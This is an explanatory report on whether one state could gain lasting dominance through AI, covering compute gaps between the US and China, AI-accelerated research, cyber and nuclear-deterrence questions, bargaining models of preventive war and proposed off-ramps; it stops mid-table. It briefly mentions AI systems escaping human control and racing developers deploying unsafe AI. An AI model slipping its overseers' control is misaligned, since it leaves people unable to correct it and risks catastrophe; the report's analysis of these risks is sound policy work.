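# Preventing one state from gaining lasting dominance through AI: arms control, shared control and other off-ramps

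## What is a decisive lead, and what counts as an off-ramp?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments describe the contest as one for strategic advantage. In past races for weapons and technology, the state that was behind often caught up. AI could break that pattern because AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI. A state with a modest head start might extend its lead faster than others could follow, then use that lead to stop them from ever catching up. An off-ramp is an arrangement that keeps the race from ending in one actor's permanent dominance. It could be a treaty, a threat, a shared institution or a deal on how to divide the gains from AI.

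### A lead, a decisive lead and an entrenched one

The usual name for the outcome people fear, a decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's book about machines that far outperform the best humans at nearly everything, defines it as an edge, in technology and whatever else matters, big enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, notes that people who want the United States to race rarely use the term. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of its competitor OpenAI, writes of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these as the same idea, which seems too quick, at least for Amodei's phrase. As Mateusz also points out,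 a country can be militarily superior and still fail to get its way, as the United States did against far weaker opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

A lead means having better models or more chips than anyone else. Even a large lead may not be decisive. Mateusz imagines a United States that would eventually win a war against China and its partners, but only with sizable losses, or one that negotiates from strength and still has to compromise. A lead becomes decisive when its holder no longer has to bargain. Nuclear weapons make this hard to achieve, since a country able to retaliate after a first strike can inflict unacceptable damage on a state that tries to dominate it. Whether AI could overcome that obstacle is disputed.

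Entrenchment is about how long a lead lasts. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, says that whether an advantage is decisive depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It adds that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb only from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use those years to stop the Soviet programme. A state ahead in AI would have a similar window. It could cripple its rivals' laboratories, cut off their chips, or write a permanent privilege for itself into international rules, and so turn a temporary lead into a position that nobody can later undo. The lead need not be decisive at the outset, only large enough for the state to keep others from closing it.

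The "one actor" need not be a state. Amodei has proposed that a coalition of democracies should seek the advantage together. A company could hold it, at least for a while, because companies build the models. Mateusz describes a small ruling class, made up of a government and the people who build its AI, that might escape the control of the country it claims to act for. States are the main subject here because they have armies, can give orders to companies and can sign treaties. But a deal that keeps two governments evenly matched does not by itself stop a faction inside one of them from taking over at home.

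### How developers build frontier AI

Developers build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, with specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. These chips come mainly from the American company Nvidia. A large data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them, along with the power supply and cooling they need. The processing power they provide is called compute.

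Training comes next. A model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, which are arbitrary at first. During a training run the chips feed the model text, code and practice problems, measure how far its output misses, and nudge the numbers so that the next attempt misses by less, over and over for weeks or months. Engineers size a run by counting the arithmetic operations in it, each of them a FLOP. The counts are huge. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in a directory of AI data centres that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Running flat out for 100 days, the site would get through about 1.4 × 10²⁷. (Real training runs reach only part of a site's theoretical speed.)

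The result is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The Chinese company Z.ai designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion of them, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per number, the file takes up about three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models), while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret.

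Running a finished model, called inference, also takes chips. Each copy occupies some of them, so a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) treats compute as essential to both training and inference, and attributes most past gains in capability to using more of it. Talent, data and better algorithms matter too, but Anthropic argues that better algorithms get more out of compute but cannot replace it, because finding them takes many experiments that run on chips.

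An agreement can only limit things that someone can count or guard. Chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers, and big data centres are visible in satellite photographs, but a training run leaves much less for an outsider to see. Model weights are close to impossible to recover once a thief has copied them.

### Where the race stands in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. The previous best was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

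Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Later measurements vary. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. In cybersecurity, that gap was six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 per cent overall for cyberattack ability in a British and American government test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

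Other reports make the gap look trivial. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These percentages conflict less with estimates in months than they seem to. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index when the best models scored over 150, which is a gap of about 5 per cent. Months are the better unit for a race because a few per cent on a test scale can represent months of work.

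These comparisons may also understate the lead, because outsiders mostly test the models that companies release. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, and Chinese laboratories have also begun to keep their best models proprietary.

It is harder to say how much of China's position is its own work, because Chinese developers train partly on answers from stronger American models, a technique known as distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made distillation more difficult. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times, citing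 anonymous sources, reported that Z.ai's flagship could slip into 2027, and that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, split Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the like. They would rather know what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. For anyone designing an off-ramp that is the more useful question. If the laggard gets much of its speed from the leader, a slowdown by the leader slows both.

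The gap in compute is far wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of the Horinger site from satellite images. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units at each building and estimated how much heat they could remove, and hence how much electricity the machines inside could draw. They used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips filled the racks. Coloured ghosts left in the images by moving fans suggested which buildings were running. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips.

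To compare Horinger with American sites, Cottier and Bye measured computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. An Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100s and Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which probably makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that would occupy all of Horinger for 100 days would take about a week on Colossus 2.

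The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 units, but even at the top of that range Colossus 2 would have eight times the capacity. Horinger is also unlikely to catch up soon. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 units in early 2028, and finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

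The United States is also ahead in national totals, which are better evidence than a comparison of two sites. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. These figures go by where chips end up, so they don't credit China with the chips its companies rent abroad. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, and name export controls as the main constraint. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could turn this advantage into a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities if they closed the remaining loopholes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that hold back its competitors, so its forecast deserves more caution than the chip counts.

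China's capability is also spread across more companies. Gul describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Limits on frontier development might need to bind only a few American companies, but they would have to cover many Chinese ones, including firms that hardly anyone had thought of as AI developers a year earlier.

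### The kinds of off-ramp

Winning the race does not count as an off-ramp, whoever wins. Anthropic's plan for democracies to gain a commanding lead is therefore not an off-ramp, although the company argues that such a lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China. An off-ramp does not have to halt AI development. The main proposals differ in what they try to change.

| Off-ramp | How it would work | What it tries to change |
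|---|---|---|
| Verified limits on AI development | States cap training runs or chips and check on each other | The size of the lead |
| Agreements on military AI | States give up certain weapons or uses | The ability to use the lead |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals threaten to disable any project that nears dominance | The size of the lead |
| Joint control | Several states govern the most advanced AI together | Who controls the lead |
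| Advance division of the gains | Rivals agree on shares before anyone knows who will win | Who gains from the lead |
| Pressure from other countries | States that supply key technology or markets attach conditions | The size of the lead, and the terms on which others share in it |

Timing matters for all of these off-ramps. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the contest over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it and the other does not, and finally both have it. A cap on training is most useful in the first two phases. An agreement to divide the gains also belongs early, because it is easiest to reach while each side still thinks it might lose. Limits on military use could still matter after one side has pulled ahead. CNAS warns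 that the phases may blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived, and governments could then miss their chance to make the arrangement they had planned.

A cap can also entrench the lead it is meant to contain. If both countries stopped training larger models tomorrow, the United States would keep its better models and roughly seven times China's compute, judging by where chips have ended up since 2022, and China would have given up its chance to catch up. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to refuse that treaty unless it included another option from the table, such as a share in the gains or a say in how the leader uses its systems.

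## Would a lead in AI become decisive, and how fast?

From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average. A lead that short would not mean dominance in most industries, but people who expect a decisive strategic advantage think it could matter much more in AI, through faster AI research, faster economic growth, cyber operations, or sensors and weapons that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Faster research matters most because it would speed up the other three.

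### From months of lead to years of progress

An intelligence explosion would begin once AI systems do enough AI research to speed up their own improvement. If the leader reaches that point seven months before the laggard, and its research then runs at four times the old pace, the leader will have made 28 months' worth of progress by the time the laggard gets there. The table gives results for other leads and speeds, in months of progress at the old pace.

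| Lead on the calendar | Research 1.7 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 7 months | 12 | 28 | 70 |
| 12 months | 20 | 48 | 120 |

A laggard that follows the same path as the leader stays seven months behind, but the leader can do more and more in those seven months, including things that stop the laggard from following. A laggard with fewer chips would also run fewer experiments and so move more slowly, though copying the leader would speed it up.

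*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, simulates two competing economies to test whether copying would close a technology gap faster than acceleration would widen it. In each economy, better AI spreads more widely, wide use teaches developers how to improve it, and the extra income buys more hardware. Without outside intervention, the gap closes through imitation if a parameter, λ, is negative, and reinforces itself if λ is positive. When λ is −0.15, which matches the rate at which research is conventionally assumed to lose its value, the gap (on a logarithmic scale) halves in a little under five years.

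Sytsma estimated how high λ could go with a short formula:

λ ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software progress, equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months. Automated research multiplies that pace by m, which Sytsma set at 4. The term s is the share of software progress that matters for overall quality, which Sytsma set at a half. The term θ is the share of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy, which Sytsma assumed was a quarter. The result is about 0.5. If rivals copied everything, θ and the result would both be zero, however fast the research went. θ is the most important input, but its value is a guess because nobody has measured it for automated research.

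Across 4,000 runs, the two economies converged about a fifth of the time. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those runs had a positive λ. These shares are not real-world probabilities, because they depend on Sytsma's choice to draw λ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which gave about five runs in eight a self-feeding gap from the start. Comparing runs within the simulation is more informative. Where capital adjusted quickly, lengthening the leader's head start from 3 months to 24 barely changed how often the economies converged, but it raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent.

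### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examining internal data on test scores, compute and headcount and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

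That estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to research that depends on judgement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

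The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines because of the finding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now think AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

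Their methods agree only roughly. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028, and the group's full forecasting model, fitted to METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, which they later raised to 75 per cent.

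AI research is speeding up, but the measured speedup falls far short of an explosion. At 1.7 times the old pace, a seven-month lead equals about a year of progress at the old pace. METR studied only one American company. If Chinese developers are getting a similar boost from their own models, the gap between the countries is growing more slowly than Anthropic's figures suggest.

### Outgrowing everyone else

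A country cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could use part of its output to build machines that do people's work, and those machines would add to the output available for building more. Its economy could then grow far faster than any large economy has before.

At such speeds, differences in growth rates between countries compound quickly. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 150 per cent a year while the other grows at 100 per cent, the first multiplies by 2.5 each year and the second by 2. The ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.25 a year, so after ten years the first economy is about nine times the size of the second (1.25¹⁰). If they grew at 3 per cent and 2 per cent instead, the faster economy would be only 10 per cent larger after ten years.

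Aschenbrenner relies on less extreme growth rates in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He describes growth in the tens of per cent a year, enough for the leaders to leave everyone else far behind within a decade. The arithmetic is right, since if two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years.

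*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a country could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. This could happen if bigger economies can invest more in automated labour, so that their growth rates keep rising. Forethought calls its conclusions tentative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

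Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, and the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the other countries together could outgrow it. To stay ahead, the leader would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since a gain like Britain's in the industrial revolution would take it to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade with the rest of the world would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs, especially the machines that make advanced chips. But an economy that doubles every year could soon recover from a large loss.

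The spread of technology is a harder problem for the leader. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and their systems might tell German workers how to convert German factories to make robots. Germany would then have both the robots and the knowledge of how to build them. Forethought concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. An alliance might make that effort against authoritarian rivals, or a small group might do so after seizing power at home.

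One reader of the essay replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed and could not keep up with a country advancing a hundred times faster than normal. That would be true if the lagging country relied on ordinary engineers, but with strong AI of its own it could reverse-engineer foreign machines much faster too.

Even a ninefold economic advantage would not let the leader dictate terms. North Korea's economy is a tiny fraction of America's, but its nuclear weapons still make attacking it extremely dangerous. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political or military dominance. Economic dominance might last, though. Forethought suggests that a country far ahead for a time could claim most of the solar system's resources before others could compete for them. Those resources are far larger than the Earth's, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

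### Breaking into a rival's systems

Cyber operations need no new factories, so a state could gain an advantage there sooner. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking that could disable much of an opponent's military. The strongest support yet for this idea came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

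Both companies told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods. If only one government knew of such flaws and kept quiet, it might be able to read its rivals' messages or impersonate their officials. How much these particular flaws would allow is not public, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

The episode also gives some support to sceptics who doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Two laboratories made discoveries of this kind at about the same time, and Anthropic and OpenAI warn that laboratories outside America are also doing research. Newer encryption standards that rest on different mathematics already offer a defence, and the two companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. The danger might last months for a well-run organisation and years for a slow government department.

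In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, considers cyber operations the most plausible area for AGI to far outperform people, but doubts that such operations could leave an enemy defenceless. Militaries can disconnect critical systems from outside networks, and Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society despite having every reason to use its whole cyber arsenal. Weisiger's argument is stronger for human hackers than for AI. Disconnection can also fail, as it did around 2010 when the Stuxnet worm reached the isolated machines controlling Iran's uranium centrifuges.

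It is less clear whether rivals catch up quickly in cyber capabilities. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society, Graylin argues that cyber advantages are highly temporary, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Anthropic's Mythos. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, and China's Kimi K3 was still far behind in the government test of July 2026.

### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

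To take away a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, an attacker would have to find the weapons, track them until its own missiles arrived, destroy nearly all of them at once, and shoot down any that survived and were launched.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves over short distances, so navies listen for submarines, but modern submarines are quiet. AI could pick out faint sounds in noisy data from many sensors, but only if those sounds reached a sensor. The leading state would have to place new sensors across large areas of ocean, which is slow and hard to hide. Missiles on trucks are probably easier to find. They move between satellite passes and shelter in tunnels, but more satellites would shorten the gaps, and AI could search the images as they came in. The missiles' owner could respond by using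 decoys and moving them more often.

Missile defence is difficult because light decoys and heavy warheads travel the same way above the atmosphere, so the defender must tell them apart or shoot at both. Better AI might help distinguish them, and automated factories could build far more interceptors, but the other side could build more missiles and decoys.

A disarming strike also has to work almost perfectly, because one surviving missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per launcher, it rises to 95 per cent.

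Weisiger therefore finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting such a strike. His argument assumes that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overturn those conditions, with "impenetrable missile defense" among the results. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also takes seriously the possibility that AI-based intelligence could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons could quickly knock out command and control. A successful attack on command and control could prevent many weapons from being launched, so the attacker would not have to destroy launchers one by one.

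None of the 2026 evidence comes close to showing that AI can do this. Weisiger's argument is more convincing for the next few years, because the leader would need large numbers of sensors and interceptors as well as better software. Over a longer period, with automated industry, the conditions he assumes could stop holding.

A lead in AI could cause trouble well before it became decisive. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a country that thinks it may lose its deterrent has reason to keep its missiles on hair-trigger alert and to treat ambiguous signals as the start of an attack. Such a country might also consider a preventive war.

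### Why a lead might fade or fail to matter

CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. The AI would have to perform specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. CNAS describes five mechanisms that might shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the global flow of information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects that follow. Some of these could hurt the leader, since the state with the most advanced AI may be the first to lose control of it or to face unrest over jobs.

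Graylin argues that AI development is not a race because it has no finish line. AGI would keep changing after it arrived, and competitors would copy it, as the Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb within four years. An author quoted by the Lowy Institute similarly argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely unless the advantage were immediately decisive. Graylin adds that models are becoming cheap commodities, so the advantage goes to whoever uses them most widely. China has more than half the world's industrial robot installations and offers models at about a tenth of American prices.

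The comparison with the atomic bomb is weaker than it looks, because a better AI model helps build its successor, while owning a bomb did not help the United States build the next one faster. The US nuclear monopoly also lasted four years, which was a short time for a 1940s weapons programme. If research ran ten times as fast, the same progress would take about five months.

But the comparison with the atomic bomb is useful for judging the risk of theft. Soviet spies stole bomb designs from Los Alamos. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that outperforms human researchers, and perhaps its weights. Stolen weights would give China an equally good model, but not the chips to run as many copies.

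Graylin's estimate that the gap between the US and China has shrunk to two or three months looks too low compared with Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. In a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially". That is a politician's summary, but the chip counts support it better than they support Graylin's estimate.

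Graylin is more persuasive about how slowly armies adopt technology. The American military can take over a year to certify a model, and Graylin cites reports that planners of the operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. On that schedule, a seven-month lead in the laboratory disappears before any soldier can use it. A government that believed it could gain a decisive advantage could waive its own rules, but it would then be relying on untested software in a war.

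War has bottlenecks that intelligence does not remove. Weisiger notes that Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble, because the Allies could have encircled the attacking force if they had understood the plan sooner. A brilliant AI might find the best gamble available, but it could still fail. In Ukraine, each new use of drones has prompted jamming and netting, and machines at the front do not last long. A military built around AI would need to replace its machines constantly, so factory output would limit what it could do. Victory on the battlefield would not guarantee lasting control either, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

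### How large a gap, and how much warning

No fixed number of months makes a lead decisive. At today's pace, seven months is very unlikely to be enough. If AI made research ten times faster, seven months would bring nearly six years' worth of progress at today's pace. The danger would then come first in cyber operations, where the leader could act without building anything. Disarming a rival's nuclear forces or gaining economic dominance would take longer, because these depend on sensors, factories and robots. Even in Sytsma's model runs where a technology lead helped the leader pull further ahead, reaching a hundredfold income advantage took about ten years on average.

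Satellites would give rivals some warning of a physical build-up, but very little of progress in software. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published this in November, after seeing data that no foreign government would normally have. Anthropic and OpenAI will not say exactly when they found the cryptographic flaws.

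Late warning would make a lasting lead harder to prevent. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own before doing all it can to restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its expansion. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where technology gaps were not self-reinforcing, but in only about 12 per cent of cases where they were. Acting early raised the latter figure only to about 25 per cent.

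If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, governments have about a year to agree on a response, which is very little time for a treaty. Waiting for proof of a decisive lead would probably take too long, but a state that is behind and acts on the first signs will sometimes respond to a false alarm.

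## Why might rivals who both fear this outcome fail to agree?

War destroys things both sides could have kept, so there is always some division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why governments that understand this may still fail to make a deal.

One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other cannot check, and has reason to bluff. In early 1904 Japan's army chief of staff put the chances of beating Russia at fifty-fifty, while the Russians expected to win easily. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them otherwise, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan. Russia refused to compromise and Japan went to war. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies this reasoning,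 which is Fearon's, to superintelligence. Progress in software is hard to see from outside, and Delaney argues that this raises the risk of war because rivals who cannot judge their relative strength will find it harder to reach a deal.

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. It can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

### A promise the stronger side has no reason to keep

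Suppose a government can see that its rival will be far stronger in two years. The rival may promise, even sincerely, to stay moderate, but once it is stronger it can demand new terms, and no court or police force exists to stop it. The government may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon points out that it need not expect a later invasion to do this. Expecting a peace on much worse terms can be enough.

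If the leader's advantage in an AI race compounds, the laggard is the declining state. A leader that expects its rival to overtake it is also a declining state. The "war" could be any costly use of force that secures a share of the stakes, such as a strike on data centres or a crippling cyberattack.

A simple model shows when the promise is not enough. Two states divide a prize worth 1 a year for N years. The declining state would win a war fought this year with probability p₁, and one fought later with probability p₂. The winner takes the whole prize for every remaining year, and the declining state suffers harm worth c whenever the war happens.

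If the declining state fights now, it can expect N·p₁ − c. If it waits, the best it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rising state sets the terms, and it will offer only just enough to make fighting pointless, which is (N − 1)·p₂ − c. The cost of war appears in both sums and cancels out, so the declining state fights now if:

N·p₁ − (N − 1)·p₂ > 1

The left side is the amount the rising state would have to hand over this year to keep the peace, and the right side is the most it could hand over.

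| Years at stake (N) | Odds of winning now (p₁) | Odds later (p₂) | Payment needed this year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.1 | War |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Peace |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Peace |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.45 | War |

With ten years at stake, peace holds only if the declining state's chance of winning a war stays above about 0.44. A longer future makes the problem worse, so it is especially serious when states fear permanent dominance. But if the chance fell from 0.5 to 0.1 by only 0.05 a year, the rising state could keep the peace each year by conceding 95 per cent of the prize at first and less over time. An off-ramp can therefore prevent war by making the shift in power smaller or slower, whereas an intelligence explosion would make it larger and faster.

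The model assumes that both states know the odds, value later years as much as this one, and are indifferent to risk. It also assumes that the rising state will later keep everything saved by avoiding war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumes that the rising state can credibly promise its rival everything except what it could win for itself by fighting. That adds both sides' war costs to the right side of the inequality. In the first row of the table, war would then break out only if those costs totaled less than 3.1 years' worth of the prize.

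Powell also works through a case with no end date, in which war destroys a share d of the prize. A patient state whose odds are about to drop by Δ fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. If the drop is 0.4, it fights only if war would destroy less than about 29 per cent of the prize. An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than that. A cyberattack or a limited strike might destroy less, if the attacker believed it would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a rival of the United States such as China could make that judgement about a strike on US data centres and chip factories.

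The historical record on preventive war is mixed. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might oblige the United States to start a war at the best available moment, but the United States never did so. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Their objection seems fair in the case of AI, since a country that loses a data centre can build another and defend it better.

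Rivals could have something to bargain over even if dominance cannot be shared. Powell argues that two states could always hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction. Both would prefer the lottery, but the loser would have to accept the result, which is the commitment problem again. Any deal to divide the gains from AI needs a way to make the promise binding.

Concessions can also shift the balance of power. In the Munich crisis of 1938, Czechoslovakia was a source of military strength as well as something to bargain over. Compute is similar, because a state that gives some up weakens its later bargaining position. In the models Powell discusses, states can make such concessions peacefully in small steps, but may fight rather than accept one that changes the balance abruptly. A treaty that required the United States to switch off half its AI chips in a day would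 be much harder to agree on than one that shut them down in stages.

### Why racers cut corners

A race can end badly without a war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals its chosen safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

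A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the other teams, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but makes winning more dangerous. Each team cuts until the two effects balance. If there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the balance falls at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

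| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More information makes things worse in every row. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so the closest races are the most dangerous. This is a problem for arms control, because inspections meant to reassure two governments could also reveal how close they are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

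I would not read the percentages as forecasts, since the teams in the model cannot make agreements and every precaution slows them down.

The direction of the effects is more useful. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk in every column, so an off-ramp that makes losing less terrible could make the race safer even without stopping it.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops this kind of model and finds a "suicide region", in which states race even though they expect to be worse off for it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains why. A disaster hurts both sides whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a state compares being first with being second. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Yet deploying the AI has a negative expected value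 inside the suicide region, so a state would do better to hold back if it were sure its rival would too, but it lacks that assurance.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The numbers here are illustrative, with State A's payoff first:

| Prisoner's dilemma | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
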